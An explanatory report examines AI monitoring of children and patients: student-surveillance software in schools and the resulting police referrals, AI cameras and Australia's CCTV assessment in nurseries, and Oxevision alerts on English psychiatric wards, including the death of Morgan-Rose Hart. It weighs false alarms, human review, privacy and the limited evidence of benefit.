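Reviewers probably spare schools many irrelevant alerts. Her example is the phrase "hit me", which is harmless in "hit me with the next question" and alarming when a child writes it about her mother. But the figure measures only how much the reviewers discarded. A reviewer who discarded 97 of every 100 items at random could report the same result. To judge the reviewers' accuracy, a school would need to know how many of the discarded items concerned a child in real danger, and how many of the alerts were right. It would also need an estimate of the dangers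 that the software never flagged. The comparison with "AI-only monitoring" is weak too, because it uses Gaggle's own unreviewed flags. A rival's software with a higher threshold might flag far less.

Lurye (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, that Gaggle alerted the Lawrence school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms caused by homework, even though Gaggle's reviewers had already checked the alerts.

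A rough calculation shows why the discarded items matter. If the 3% figure held in Lawrence, the 1,200 alerts were what remained of about 40,000 flagged items, and reviewers discarded the other 38,800. If one in 100 of those concerned a child in danger, reviewers dismissed about 390 real cases, nearly as many real cases as they passed on. If the rate was one in 10,000, they dismissed about four, and Gaggle's figure is compatible with either rate.

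### What the schools did with the alerts

In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged students' work from a photography class as nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. By then the software had already deleted the photographs from their school accounts, removing the evidence the school needed to check the alert. Students who had kept copies on their own devices used them to show that the alarm was false, and the district later adjusted the settings.

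Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025. One of their allegations, reported in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, is that the monitoring software Gaggle frequently intercepts requests for help that pupils send from school accounts, particularly about their mental health, before they reach the teacher, counsellor or parent. If so, the school may still receive an alert, but the adult the pupil chose to tell won't know she wrote. The district denies restricting anyone's speech. It argues that the flagged material wasn't constitutionally protected because it could involve obscenity or threats, among other things, the Lawrence Journal-World reported.

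The case continued after the district changed software. Judge Kathryn Vratil found that the district had changed its vendor but not the behaviour the students complained about, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She dismissed the claims of students who had already graduated. A jury trial is due in January 2027, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). Vratil has also ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it delayed answering their requests for public records. The records dispute matters to anyone assessing these tools because the companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so outsiders depend on what districts have recorded.

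In the school district of Vancouver, Washington, the monitoring software Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. Many of the alerts were serious. Others concerned an essay about the importance of consent, or a short story with a mildly violent scene, whose author had to visit the principal's office. Pupils at an arts school may well write more dark fiction than most, and so set off more alerts without being in more danger.

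Staff in Vancouver find some of these false alarms useful. Chele Pierce, a high school counsellor, told Bryan and Lurye that an alert gave her a chance to meet a pupil she might not know and "build that relationship". That seems realistic for a counsellor who receives three or four alerts a month, as one of her colleagues in the district does, but it would be harder to keep up with 20 a day.

The same colleague said that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases, and that families often had no idea anything was wrong. But telling parents can harm the student. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Another student had written something private for an assignment after a teacher, who didn't know the school was trying out Gaggle, promised confidentiality. Gaggle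 then alerted school officials. Surveys had found that most staff considered the software helpful, but the board voted to drop it in 2023. In cases like the first, the alert about self-harm may be accurate, but the reviewer still has to decide whom to tell and how much, and a confidence score doesn't help with that decision.

Human review also creates copies of what children wrote. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents because Gaggle stored its screenshots at links that needed no password. The company said emergency contacts need to open alerts quickly, often on their phones late at night. It now requires a login after 72 hours, but until then anyone with the link can still read the screenshot.

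### Nights, weekends and the police

Monitoring software can flag a message in the middle of the night, so someone needs to be available to read the alert then. Ten of the 14 companies in the study by O'Daffer and colleagues reported having staff on call outside school hours to support the school's own staff. Lightspeed says its specialists will work through a list of contacts at 2 a.m., trying school staff first, then the central office, then emergency contacts. It says they can also call the emergency services directly when a situation warrants it.

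Researchers who studied these tools for RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others. They reported in TIME that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the local police at weekends and on holidays, when no employee is available to read them. The schools reason that a child in crisis should get help at once, which is surely right when a pupil has already taken an overdose. But if a pupil has written a gloomy poem, a police officer who has never met her both reviews the alert and responds to it.

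The best-known figures on what happens after an alert come from Polk County, Florida, a school district of more than 100,000 pupils. Officers told the school board at public meetings that the safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. According to Lurye, these led to "72 involuntary hospitalization cases" under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. That is about one case for every seven alerts.

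The 72 cases were involuntary examinations, not arrests, and they were not necessarily mistakes. Some of these children may be alive because an officer came. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, said that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging, and that it didn't help their mental health. Both could be true of the same child. For anyone to weigh the benefits against the harms, the district would have to report what the examinations found and what happened to the pupils in the other alerts, some of whom may have needed help that they didn't get.

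Police contact doesn't seem to be rare elsewhere. Mote cites research in which 44% of teachers said they knew of students whom police had contacted because of monitoring on a school device. The share of students contacted could be far lower, since every teacher in a large school may have heard about the same case. At an arts school in West Palm Beach that was trying out Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. A student who interviewed the teacher for the school newspaper told Lurye that the two "were taken away like five minutes later".

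### When the response is fixed in advance

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends on her school email account. They teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, which she is not. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she answered, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle, the software the school used to monitor pupils' accounts, flagged the message, and she was arrested before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not talk to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required her to have a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

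Her mother called the comment wrong and stupid but said the context showed it was no threat. That context was much less useful under a Tennessee law passed in 2023, which requires any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to the police immediately. According to the Elizabethton Star's *‘You can blame Gov. Bill Lee’*, the law defines such a threat as speech that a "reasonable person" could conclude would lead to serious injury or death for two or more people.

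A law like this removes the reviewer's discretion in two ways. Even an administrator who is certain that a message is a joke must still ask whether a reasonable person could take it seriously. And if she has to report immediately, she has little time to find out. School administrators cited the girl's one message. The full transcript, with the teasing and the question about Thursday, came to light only when her mother obtained it later. A reviewer who has to pass everything on also passes on every false alarm, so the human check does not improve precision.

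The law doesn't fully explain what happened, though. A duty to report a message doesn't require anyone to strip-search its author, and the police and the court made their own decisions. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended, which is to catch early signs before a problem reaches the police. "I wish that was treated as a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment," he told Lurye. He may well mean it, but a vendor doesn't control what a school does with an alert, and Gaggle sells to schools in states that have such reporting laws.

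The families of the girl and another child sued the school board. A federal judge let the case proceed, finding a plausible claim that the board had violated the students' due process rights by suspending them, according to ProPublica. Tennessee's law also affects children when no monitoring software is involved. Swaby and Pfleger (2025), in *A Tennessee School Agreed to Pay $100,000*, reported that a charter school in Chattanooga agreed to pay that amount to settle a claim that it had wrongly reported an 11-year-old boy to the police. Monitoring software gives schools under such a law many more remarks to report, including ones that no adult would have overheard.

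Schools can also choose to be rigid. At Marana High School in Arizona, a boy was at home drafting an email to his English teacher about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes. The last, which he read aloud to his mother, threatened in mock slang to shoot up the school unless the grade improved. He never sent or saved it. Less than an hour later, the principal telephoned his mother to say that the school's technology had detected a threat from her son. She explained that it was a joke, and he had a spotless disciplinary record, but the school suspended him. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, a scathing commentary on the case, points out that the boy had shown the very restraint a school should want. The family's lawsuit is before a state court.

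Within the hour, a senior member of staff phoned a witness who had heard the joke. This procedure is close to how human oversight should work, but the witness's evidence made no difference to the decision.

### The case for the tools

People who work with these systems describe children the systems have helped. A middle school pupil near Seattle, who may have been a victim of trafficking, used Gaggle to communicate with staff. Susan Enfield, the district's former superintendent, told Bryan and Lurye that the pupil knew a member of staff was reading and was in effect asking for help. Officials in Lawrence say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A superintendent told the RAND researchers that monitoring can identify at-risk pupils whom staff have not already noticed. This is probably the strongest argument for the tools, because counsellors won't know to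 approach a child they have no reason to worry about.

The tools are also cheap. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three school years, or about $5 per pupil per year. The district would have paid roughly the same for one extra counsellor, who could not have read what 22,000 pupils write at night. Preventing even a few deaths would justify many awkward conversations in the principal's office, but it is much less clear that it would justify arrests like the one in Tennessee.

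Nobody has shown how many deaths the tools prevent. RAND's 2023 report found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Its researchers wrote in TIME that no study had followed up flagged pupils to learn whether they were at risk, or counted the at-risk pupils the software missed. The American Academy of Pediatrics accepts that early detection could be an important benefit, but said in January 2025 that there was not enough data to know how well the tools identify the right pupils. NBCC (2025), a professional body for counsellors, urges its members to understand how often the systems may generate false positives, but this is hard to do while the companies don't publish their false-positive rates.

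*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared youth suicide rates in 65 American counties where schools made sustained use of Beacon, GoGuardian's monitoring tool, with rates in 1,236 control counties. The rates were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for demographics and region.

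The study is stronger evidence than an anecdote because it compares how suicide rates changed over time in both groups. But it did not assign Beacon to counties at random. Counties whose schools bought the tool and kept using it may also have hired counsellors or trained teachers, and adjusting for demographics would not remove those effects. The result is also surprisingly large for software that can act only on what young people do on school systems. The study acknowledges that causal inferences are limited. GoGuardian (2025) is less careful and presents the result as part of a "proven track record of helping save lives". The company also estimates that Beacon has prevented 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about what each student would have done without the alert, which nobody could observe.

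Pupils' reactions could weaken any benefit over time. The counsellor in Vancouver who called Gaggle good for catching suicide and self-harm added that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. In Owasso, Oklahoma, a girl who learned about the software stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. Software that monitors only school accounts will miss a pupil who moves her worst thoughts to a private phone, and the school may take the lack of alerts as a sign that she is fine.

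Owasso also shows that alerts achieve little if adults don't act on what they already know. Its schools received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 168 for harassment. In 2024 a teenager at the high school died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. School officials said they did not measure whether Gaggle works, but believed it had saved lives.

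### When a chatbot or social app flags the child

Some social media companies now screen what teenagers write for signs of danger, as schools do. A Florida lawyer, Shahar Pasch, told Lurye about a client who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software flagged the joke and the company reported it to the FBI. Officers arrested the girl at her school later the same day. The police became involved before any teacher or counsellor who knew her could say what she was like.

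Teenagers also confide in chatbots, and the writing that Gaggle flagged in Vancouver included role-play sessions with them. Unlike software that scans email, a chatbot can ask the child a question straight away. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how Alongside, a company that provides a wellness chatbot to schools, has built its review around this. Software screens everything a pupil types for mentions of self-harm, suicide, violence towards others, abuse or harassment. If it detects a possible risk, the chatbot tells the pupil that it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly.

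If the pupil says yes and confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks standard questions about its severity, directs the pupil to a crisis line and helps write a safety plan. Meanwhile, the system automatically emails and texts school staff, without needing approval from an Alongside employee. The school then appears to be responsible for deciding whether to call parents or the police. If the pupil says no, a member of the company's clinical team reads the conversation within 24 hours to check that the alarm was false.

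Reviewers at Gaggle and Lightspeed decide which flags a school should hear about. Alongside's clinicians check the flags that would otherwise be dropped, so they may find missed events, which Gaggle's 3% figure doesn't measure. The weakness is the delay, because a teenager who intends to hurt herself tonight has good reason to answer no, and the clinician may not read her conversation until tomorrow.

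## Can AI cameras help staff supervise young children in nurseries?

AI cameras could plausibly help nursery staff notice short, visible lapses in supervision, such as a child left in the playground when the group goes indoors. But there is little evidence that cameras of any kind make nurseries safer. The strongest argument for them is that investigators can check the footage after an incident, which doesn't require AI.

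### What the software can recognise

AI camera vendors advertise alerts for falls, gaps in supervision and children who may be alone. A worker who answers an alert has to find the right room, look at the child, help if necessary and log whether the alert was correct. Someone else has to watch her group in the meantime. If she is the only adult with that group, answering the alert leaves those children unsupervised.

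If a nursery gets ten alerts a day and each takes two minutes to check and log, staff would spend 100 minutes on them over a five-day week, which most nurseries could probably manage. At 60 alerts a day, they would spend ten hours. The timing of the alerts may matter more than the total, because staff can't leave them until nap time.

Some alerts will describe the footage accurately but wrongly suggest that a child is in danger. The English government accepts supervision by hearing as an alternative to sight, but cameras don't show that a worker is listening. If a worker is around the corner listening to a child wash his hands, the camera shows a child with no adult.

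Headcounts raise a similar problem in Australia. The law there sets a minimum ratio of staff to children across the whole building, not in each room, so software that compared adults with children room by room would raise alerts about centres that were complying. Those alerts might still be useful because some providers reportedly use this flexibility to save money on staff, according to *Improve the centre environment*, a chapter of the Victorian Government's rapid review of child safety. But a room leader can't fix a staff shortage by answering an alert, so it would make more sense to send that information to the provider's head office or the regulator.

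A nursery also has to decide what counts as a correct alert. If a child stood alone in a hallway for 20 seconds and nothing happened, one worker might log the alert as true because the child was alone, and another might log it as false because he was safe. The system's measured precision could therefore vary widely depending on who was on shift.

Abuse is much harder to detect than a fall. An abuser can choose a place the cameras don't cover, and some abuse looks like ordinary care, since nursery staff have to lift, hold and undress small children all day. Software could more easily detect a situation that makes abuse possible, such as one adult alone with a child. The Victorian review calls for a "four eyes" standard, under which two adults should be able to see each other whenever they are with children. It acknowledges that small centres, especially rural ones, don't have enough staff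 to do this at all hours. In such a centre, the software might raise an alert every morning when the first worker arrived, and almost none of those alerts would concern abuse.

### Recording, sampling and live alerts

Most Australian centres with cameras use them only to record, and no one watches the footage unless a regulator or the police need it for an investigation. The Victorian review heard that searching footage is slow and laborious unless investigators have a reasonably precise time for the incident.

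A nursery can look for problems earlier by having someone watch a sample of recordings each week. A centre that has eight cameras and opens ten hours a day produces 400 hours of footage in a five-day week. A manager who watches two hours at normal speed sees 0.5% of it.

Suppose a worker mistreats a child for a few minutes once a week, always in view of a camera. A manager who watches two randomly chosen hours of footage a week has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one incident in 40 weeks. Watching four hours a week raises that to about 33%. Choosing footage from the riskiest rooms and times, if she knows them, helps far more. If this makes her ten times as likely to see the incident in any given week, two hours a week gives her an 87% chance. These figures assume that she recognises mistreatment when she sees it, and that the worker can't guess which footage she will watch.

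Software with live alerts can analyse all 400 hours, which no manager could do. But it detects only the events its designers built it to recognise, and someone has to respond to each alert at once. A nursery could instead use the software to choose which footage the manager reviews, for example by listing the times when one adult was alone with a child. She could watch those clips after the children had gone home, and change the rota if the same worker was often alone with a child.

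### Australia's national assessment

The largest attempt to study these arrangements took place in Australia, where education ministers commissioned a national assessment of closed-circuit television (CCTV) in August 2025. More than 300 early childhood services took part, and data collection ran from April to June 2026, according to the Australian Department of Education. Nous Group, a consultancy, designed and ran the assessment, and KPMG independently evaluated the findings. An expert panel advised them, including members from the federal police, the privacy regulator and the workforce's two main unions.

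In December 2025, the Australian Department of Education presented nurseries with a plan that had six scenarios. The hours are the designers' estimates of the time they would ask of staff, not the time staff later spent.

| Scenario | Who looks at the footage | Weekly time asked of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Existing cameras, used as before | The regulator, during investigations | No routine review |
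| Cameras that the regulator orders for certain services (New South Wales only) | The regulator, during investigations | No routine review |
| A provider puts cameras in some of its services | Staff, who sample footage by risk | About 2 hours of review and 1 of reporting |
| A large provider puts cameras in all its services | The provider chooses: random, risk-based or incidental review, or investigations only | About 2 to 4 hours of review and 1 of reporting |
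| Individual services review their own footage | Staff, who look for safety problems and at the quality of practice | About 4 hours of review and 1 of reporting |
| Cameras with AI | Software, with staff acting on its alerts | About 1 hour of reporting, plus the time alerts take |

A service that reviewed its own footage would spend about five hours a week on it, roughly an eighth of a full-time job. The AI scenario appears to need the least work, but only because the plan includes no estimate of the time staff would spend on alerts. Whether it saves time depends on the number of alerts and how long each takes to resolve.

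In the AI scenario, staff also had to log accurate and false alerts by type of harm, which can help a manager decide which alerts to keep. Suppose a nursery gets 100 alerts about falls, of which 80 are right, and 900 about supervision gaps, of which 90 are right. Overall precision is 17%, and a manager who saw only that figure might give up on the software. With the breakdown, she could keep the fall alerts, which are right 80% of the time, and turn off or adjust the others.

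The log would still omit missed events unless someone compared it with the nursery's other incident records. Services had to provide incident data at the start of the assessment, but the plan didn't list this comparison among the staff's tasks.

The assessment covered how cameras affect parents' sense of safety and staff culture and behaviour, how services can best manage and use the footage, and what the cameras cost. The department told nurseries at the outset that the assessment was not designed to show whether cameras reduce the number of child safety incidents. A centre where parents felt reassured and staff found the system easy to use would look like a success on several of the assessment's measures, even if the children were no safer.

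There were good reasons not to promise more. Three months in 300 services is equivalent to 75 years in a single nursery. Even if one nursery in 100 had a serious abuse case each year, which is probably far too high an estimate, the researchers could expect less than one case across all 300 services. More common incidents, such as a child left unsupervised, would have been easier to count but hard to interpret. New cameras reveal lapses that nobody used to record, so recorded incidents could rise while children became safer.

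Elsewhere, the department seems to expect more of the assessment. It says there is "no clear evidence one way or the other" on whether CCTV makes a difference. It adds that few studies examine whether cameras prevent crime or help with investigations and prosecutions, and that the assessment was designed to address these gaps. Governments could learn something about investigations from an assessment designed this way, but very little about prevention. Even for investigations, the assessment period was short. The Victorian review had called for a national trial long enough to show fully what footage contributes.

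The participants were also unusual, because services applied to join and had to have working cameras already or be willing to install them by February 2026. The designers wanted a mix of regions, sizes and types of owner, which helps, but services that volunteer to have their practice reviewed may be better run than those that don't. Small and medium providers could share up to $15 million in payments for taking part, so they may have accepted costs that they wouldn't accept without a subsidy.

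Nous and KPMG delivered their final reports to governments, and education ministers were due to consider the findings in November 2026. The department's account of the project, written before that meeting, gives no results, including how many services used AI or how often the alerts were right. The department says the assessment is not preparation for a national rollout and that its aims include consistent guidelines on matters such as how long to keep footage.

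### What footage has done in abuse cases

Much of the pressure for cameras comes from three English cases. *Letter from Minister Smith to Lord Storey OPQ* (Smith, 2026) refers to abuse at nurseries in Cheadle in 2022 and Twickenham in 2024, and to a case at a Camden nursery that closed in 2024.

Recordings were important evidence in the first two cases. The Cheadle nursery's cameras showed nine-month-old Genevieve Meehan strapped face down to a beanbag for more than an hour and a half before she died. Prosecutors used the footage to convict a nursery worker of manslaughter. In Twickenham, colleagues saw a worker pinching children, and the police then found many more assaults on the recordings.

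These cases are the strongest argument for having cameras, because babies can't testify. But cameras were already running in both nurseries and did not prevent the abuse, and in Twickenham the first useful alert came from a colleague. Campaigners for live monitoring could reply that nobody was watching the footage live. Software might have flagged the baby who lay face down for so long, but it would have had to distinguish her from a room full of babies who were safely asleep.

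In the Camden case, a human check failed badly when an investigation overseen by the council cleared the abuser three years before his arrest (Eichler, 2026, *Nursery abuser cleared by council-overseen inquiry three years before arrest*). Footage might have changed the result if a camera had covered the right place and the nursery had kept the recording. It might also have shown nothing unusual and made investigators more confident in clearing him.

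The Wheeler Review, an independent review of the childcare regulator in New South Wales, Australia, noted that the regulator had used CCTV in several investigations. Footage can also protect staff who report a colleague. Some people told the Victorian review that a worker could raise a concern anonymously if a recording could support it, because the case would not depend on her word.

There is less reason to think that cameras deter abuse. Israel has had a law on daycare cameras for about six years, which politicians presented as the beginning of a revolution. But abuse has continued and the cameras don't deter it, according to *המצלמות מייצרות מצג שווא מסוכן של פעוטות הבטוחים מפני פגיעה* (The cameras create a dangerous false picture of toddlers who are safe from harm), an article in the Israeli newspaper Maariv. The article also reports that daycare managers don't have to show parents the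 footage.

The cameras may have deterred some abusers even though abuse continued, and footage may have exposed cases that would once have stayed secret. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare similar centres with and without cameras, or at least have a reliable count of abuse cases from before the law.

Footage does not guarantee a prosecution either. Walla's *המשבר בפיקוח על המעונות* (2026), a news article on the crisis in daycare supervision, reports that only about a fifth of Israeli police files on violence against children lead to an indictment. The figure does not separate files with footage from those without, so it cannot show whether cameras make an indictment more likely. At a parliamentary committee on children's rights, speakers called for the suspension of institutions without working cameras, which suggests that a law requiring cameras had not kept them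 all running.

Australia's national childcare authority concluded from Israeli research, in a review of child safety, that cameras give the impression of preventing harm but do not stop it, and that educators and parents worried about privacy. It also quoted the disability care regulator's guidance that CCTV may "capture" abuse and neglect but doesn't prevent it. The authority decided not to recommend more cameras. It asked instead for rules for services that already had them, covering what families are told, how footage is stored and how quickly regulators and police can get it.

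All of this evidence concerns ordinary recording. Live alerts could in theory work better because they let someone step in during an incident, but the system would have to detect abuse as it happened without sending staff too many false alerts about routine care, such as nappy changes.

### Why the reviews put staffing first

The Victorian review heard strong disagreement about cameras and concluded that governments should fund staffing and skills before CCTV. Stakeholders overwhelmingly said that having enough trained, experienced and confident staff matters most for safety. A second adult in the room can notice rough handling, ask about it and take the child, while a camera can at best alert someone who then has to come to the room.

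Some of the review's other proposals serve the same purpose as a camera by helping staff see each other all day, without recording anyone or producing false alarms. Staff can turn a nappy-changing table so that colleagues can see the person using it, or move a display that blocks the view. Glass doors and panels cost more, so the review recommended federal grants for them.

Supporters of cameras could fairly object that nurseries could have both. A second adult can look away, or be a friend of the abuser, while a recording can still be checked the next day. The review's main answer is about money, as it heard repeated concerns that nurseries would pay for cameras with funds they needed for staff. This risk is serious because, as the review also heard, some providers already hire less qualified workers because they are cheaper.

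The NSW Legislative Council's *Early childhood education and care sector in New South Wales* (2026), the report of a long inquiry by a parliamentary committee, reached a similar view. It found CCTV useful for regulation and investigation, but "no substitute for adequate staffing and supervision". The Wheeler Review recommended that the state's regulator be able to order cameras in existing services that cause it specific concern, and that the state consider requiring them in all new ones. The government then announced a trial in which the regulator would direct services to install cameras and could use the footage to investigate complaints.

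Installing cameras in services with known problems makes better use of them than installing them everywhere, because danger should be more common in those services. But this approach relies on a regulator that acts. The same parliamentary inquiry found that the New South Wales regulator had failed to respond appropriately to services with long histories of breaches and safety incidents. If a regulator doesn't follow up the warnings it already has, being able to request recordings will not help much.

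#### False reassurance

Many people told the Victorian review that cameras could make staff complacent, less vigilant and less likely to speak up. This was opinion rather than measured evidence, but it fits what Skitka and colleagues found in aviation. Live alerts could make the problem worse than recording alone does, because workers may expect a warning when a child is in trouble.

Parents can also be reassured too easily. If they feel safer because a camera covers the playroom, they may ask fewer questions about who changes their child's nappy. This is one reason to be careful with the Australian survey results, since parents feeling safer is good news only if their children are actually safer.

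#### Privacy and stolen images

Cameras are most intrusive in some of the places where they might be most useful. An adult is more likely to be alone with an undressed child in a nappy-changing area or toilet than in the main playroom, but many families would understandably object to recording there. Keeping cameras out of these areas leaves abusers a predictable blind spot. Under the "four eyes" rule, a second adult watching a nappy change also reduces the child's privacy, but doesn't create a recording that could be stolen.

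More cameras produce more footage of children that hackers or dishonest staff could steal. Stakeholders in Victoria asked how a small community nursery could protect its data better than the airlines and telecoms companies that had suffered large breaches. Australia's assessment addressed this risk in its planned conditions, which included a privacy impact assessment, rules about who could view footage and how, storage within Australia, a set of recommended cybersecurity measures and a plan for responding to an attack. A large provider can hire people to do this work, but in a nursery with one manager and six staff, the manager may have to do it herself.

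Live alerts might reduce the number of people who watch footage, if staff open only the clips the software flags. The security problem remains, because the cameras still film everyone, and any clips a vendor keeps would be another copy to protect.

### England's panel and planned pilot

England has moved towards guidance and further testing. In December 2025, the education secretary announced an expert panel to review digital devices and CCTV in nurseries, a minister told MPs in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Nurseries and Early Years Providers* (2026). The sentencing in February 2026 of Vincent Chan, a nursery worker who admitted multiple sexual assaults on children, added to the pressure. Lester Aldridge, a law firm that advises nurseries, wrote afterwards that the question was now how soon CCTV would become mandatory, rather than whether nurseries should use it.

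The government was more cautious that month. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Nurseries* (2026), it said that each provider could decide whether to install cameras, subject to safeguarding and data protection rules, and that CCTV worked best alongside a strong safeguarding culture, training and supervision. *Is mandatory CCTV in nurseries after abuse cases necessary?* (2026), an article by the training provider Safeguarding Network, argued that managers could identify unsafe practice more quickly if they reviewed footage regularly, but that cameras were not a complete solution.

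The panel's findings appeared on 3 December 2026 as the Department for Education's *Digital devices and CCTV use in early years independent report*. The panel considered whether video surveillance should be mandatory, what its benefits and limits are, and what safeguards digital devices need. Its review covered registered nurseries, childminders and school-based nurseries, but not reception classes. The panel made recommendations on surveillance, personal and nursery-owned devices, cybersecurity and data protection.

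On the same day, the Department for Education published *Using video surveillance in early years settings* (2026), guidance for providers that already have cameras. It covers the role and limitations of surveillance, safeguarding risks, children's privacy and how to make sure a system serves its intended purpose. The department covers AI at least partly in separate companion guidance on digital devices, AI and data protection. A general duty to install cameras does not seem imminent, because the surveillance guidance is for existing users and the department plans to expand it after a pilot.

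The department's announcement doesn't give the size or date of the pilot. ADI Communications' *Nursery CCTV UK Law & GDPR Guide (2026–2027)*, a marketing page from a company that installs cameras, gives a budget of £570,000 and a date of September 2027. These figures need official confirmation, particularly because the company benefits if nurseries believe cameras will be required. If the budget is about right, the pilot could show how staff use cameras and how much time they spend on them, but it would probably be too small to show whether cameras reduce serious abuse, which is rare.

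The government is discussing regular, protected time for nursery staff to raise safeguarding worries, the Education Hub reports. It is also giving Ofsted, which inspects nurseries in England, stronger powers to act on risks across a whole chain. Protected time costs money too, since someone else has to look after the children while a worker talks to her manager. But it would help in cases like the one in Twickenham, where someone in the room noticed the abuse.

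## What happens when software watches patients and care-home residents?

A nurse who gets an alert about a patient can usually walk to the bedroom and look. On several English psychiatric wards, staff relied on a screen instead, and patients died. In some of these cases, someone had muted or reset an alert from the software.

The best-documented system is Oxevision, which about half of England's mental health trusts (the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals) have used. Its maker, Oxehealth, grew out of Oxford University and rebranded as LIO in August 2025, according to the National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a group led by people with experience of mental ill health. Some hospitals now call the system LIO too.

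### What the camera records and what staff see

A secure unit on the bedroom wall contains a camera and an infrared lamp, which lets the camera film in the dark. Software uses the video to estimate the pulse and breathing rate of a patient who is keeping still. It also tracks where the patient is and raises alerts about certain movements. Staff use the system on a tablet or a screen in the ward office.

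The picture staff see depends on what they are doing. RDaSH's *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy*, the current rules of an NHS trust in northern England, describes four kinds.

| Use | What starts it | What staff see |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse and breathing check | A member of staff asks for a reading | Clear live video for up to 15 seconds |
| Activity alert | The patient leaves the bed or the room, for example, or a second person may have come in | A blurred image |
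| Replay of the last alert | A member of staff asks for it within 24 hours | A blurred clip of up to five minutes either side of the alert |
| Incident investigation | The trust asks the company for footage | Clear video if the request comes within 24 hours, otherwise blurred |

The 15-second limit restricts what staff can watch, but the camera films continuously, and the system keeps clear video for 24 hours before deleting it. At a public inquiry in October 2025, a barrister asked Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy. She replied, "Possibly, yes," according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

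The system measures breathing, but it raises no alert if a patient's breathing slows or stops. A nurse finds out only by asking for a reading or checking on the patient. A night without alerts is therefore easy to misread, because it may mean only that the patient stayed in bed.

Moving the bed can also make alerts about it unreliable. The software adjusts to small movements, such as those made during cleaning, but if someone moves the bed across the room or turns it by 90 degrees, staff have to tell the company so that it can adjust the system.

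### How a nurse should respond

Suppose a nurse uses a tablet for a patient's hourly check at 3 a.m. so as not to wake him. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025) includes an operating procedure for such checks on its psychiatric intensive care unit. If the patient is moving, the nurse records his position and tries again two minutes later. If he is still but the software can't find a breathing rate, she may repeat the reading once. If that fails too, she must check him in person.

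RDaSH tells staff to go to the bedroom whenever bedding hides the patient's face, body or breathing. They should normally confirm an abnormal reading by hand before escalating, but they shouldn't delay emergency help to look at the screen.

The two trusts handle alerts differently. In North Staffordshire, nurses can look at the blurred image first but must then check the patient in person. At RDaSH, they use the image to decide whether an in-person check is needed. The North Staffordshire rule means nurses must walk to the room for every false alarm, but it prevents them from dismissing a real alert based on the image alone. The RDaSH rule avoids some of those walks, but nurses have to rely on a blurred image that may hide the detail they need. A bedroom camera is also little help when the patient is behind a bathroom door.

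A nurse at the bedside can confirm that a patient is breathing, but she can also ask how he is, notice that he has stopped eating or see something dangerous in his hand. He may tell her something he wouldn't have pressed a call bell to say. RDaSH calls in-person observation its "standard and expected practice" and requires staff to record a clinical reason whenever they use the screen instead.

North Staffordshire's procedure is less consistent. It says that Oxevision doesn't replace the trust's observation policy, but it also explains who must approve using it "to replace observations". One of its examples is a patient on hourly checks who needs to sleep. Letting a patient sleep is a kind reason to stay out of the room, but it could apply to many patients on a ward at night.

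### Alerts that nobody followed up

Morgan-Rose Hart, who was autistic and had just turned 18, died in July 2022 after staff found her unresponsive in her bathroom at a psychiatric unit in Harlow, Essex. According to *Morgan-Rose Hart* (Hayes, 2023), the coroner's report on preventing future deaths, staff last physically checked her at 14:06. The monitoring system, Oxevision, raised an alert whenever a patient spent more than three minutes in the bathroom, and staff then had to check in person. Someone reset her bathroom alert at 15:31, but nobody went to her until 16:20.

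Staff also tried several times to take her vital signs through the system but couldn't, because the screen showed that she was in the bathroom. The software showed her location correctly throughout, and each failed reading was another reason to check on her in person. Meanwhile, someone falsified the records of her hourly checks. The inquest jury concluded that she died by misadventure, contributed to by neglect.

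The trust never established who had reset the alert. Staff borrowed one another's security passes, and the trust's records of who held which pass were inaccurate. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Morgan-Rose Hart*, most of the ward's staff had no training in Oxevision, although they were using it for most observations, in breach of the trust's policy. After the inquest, the coroner was still concerned that some staff might be using the system instead of face-to-face checks.

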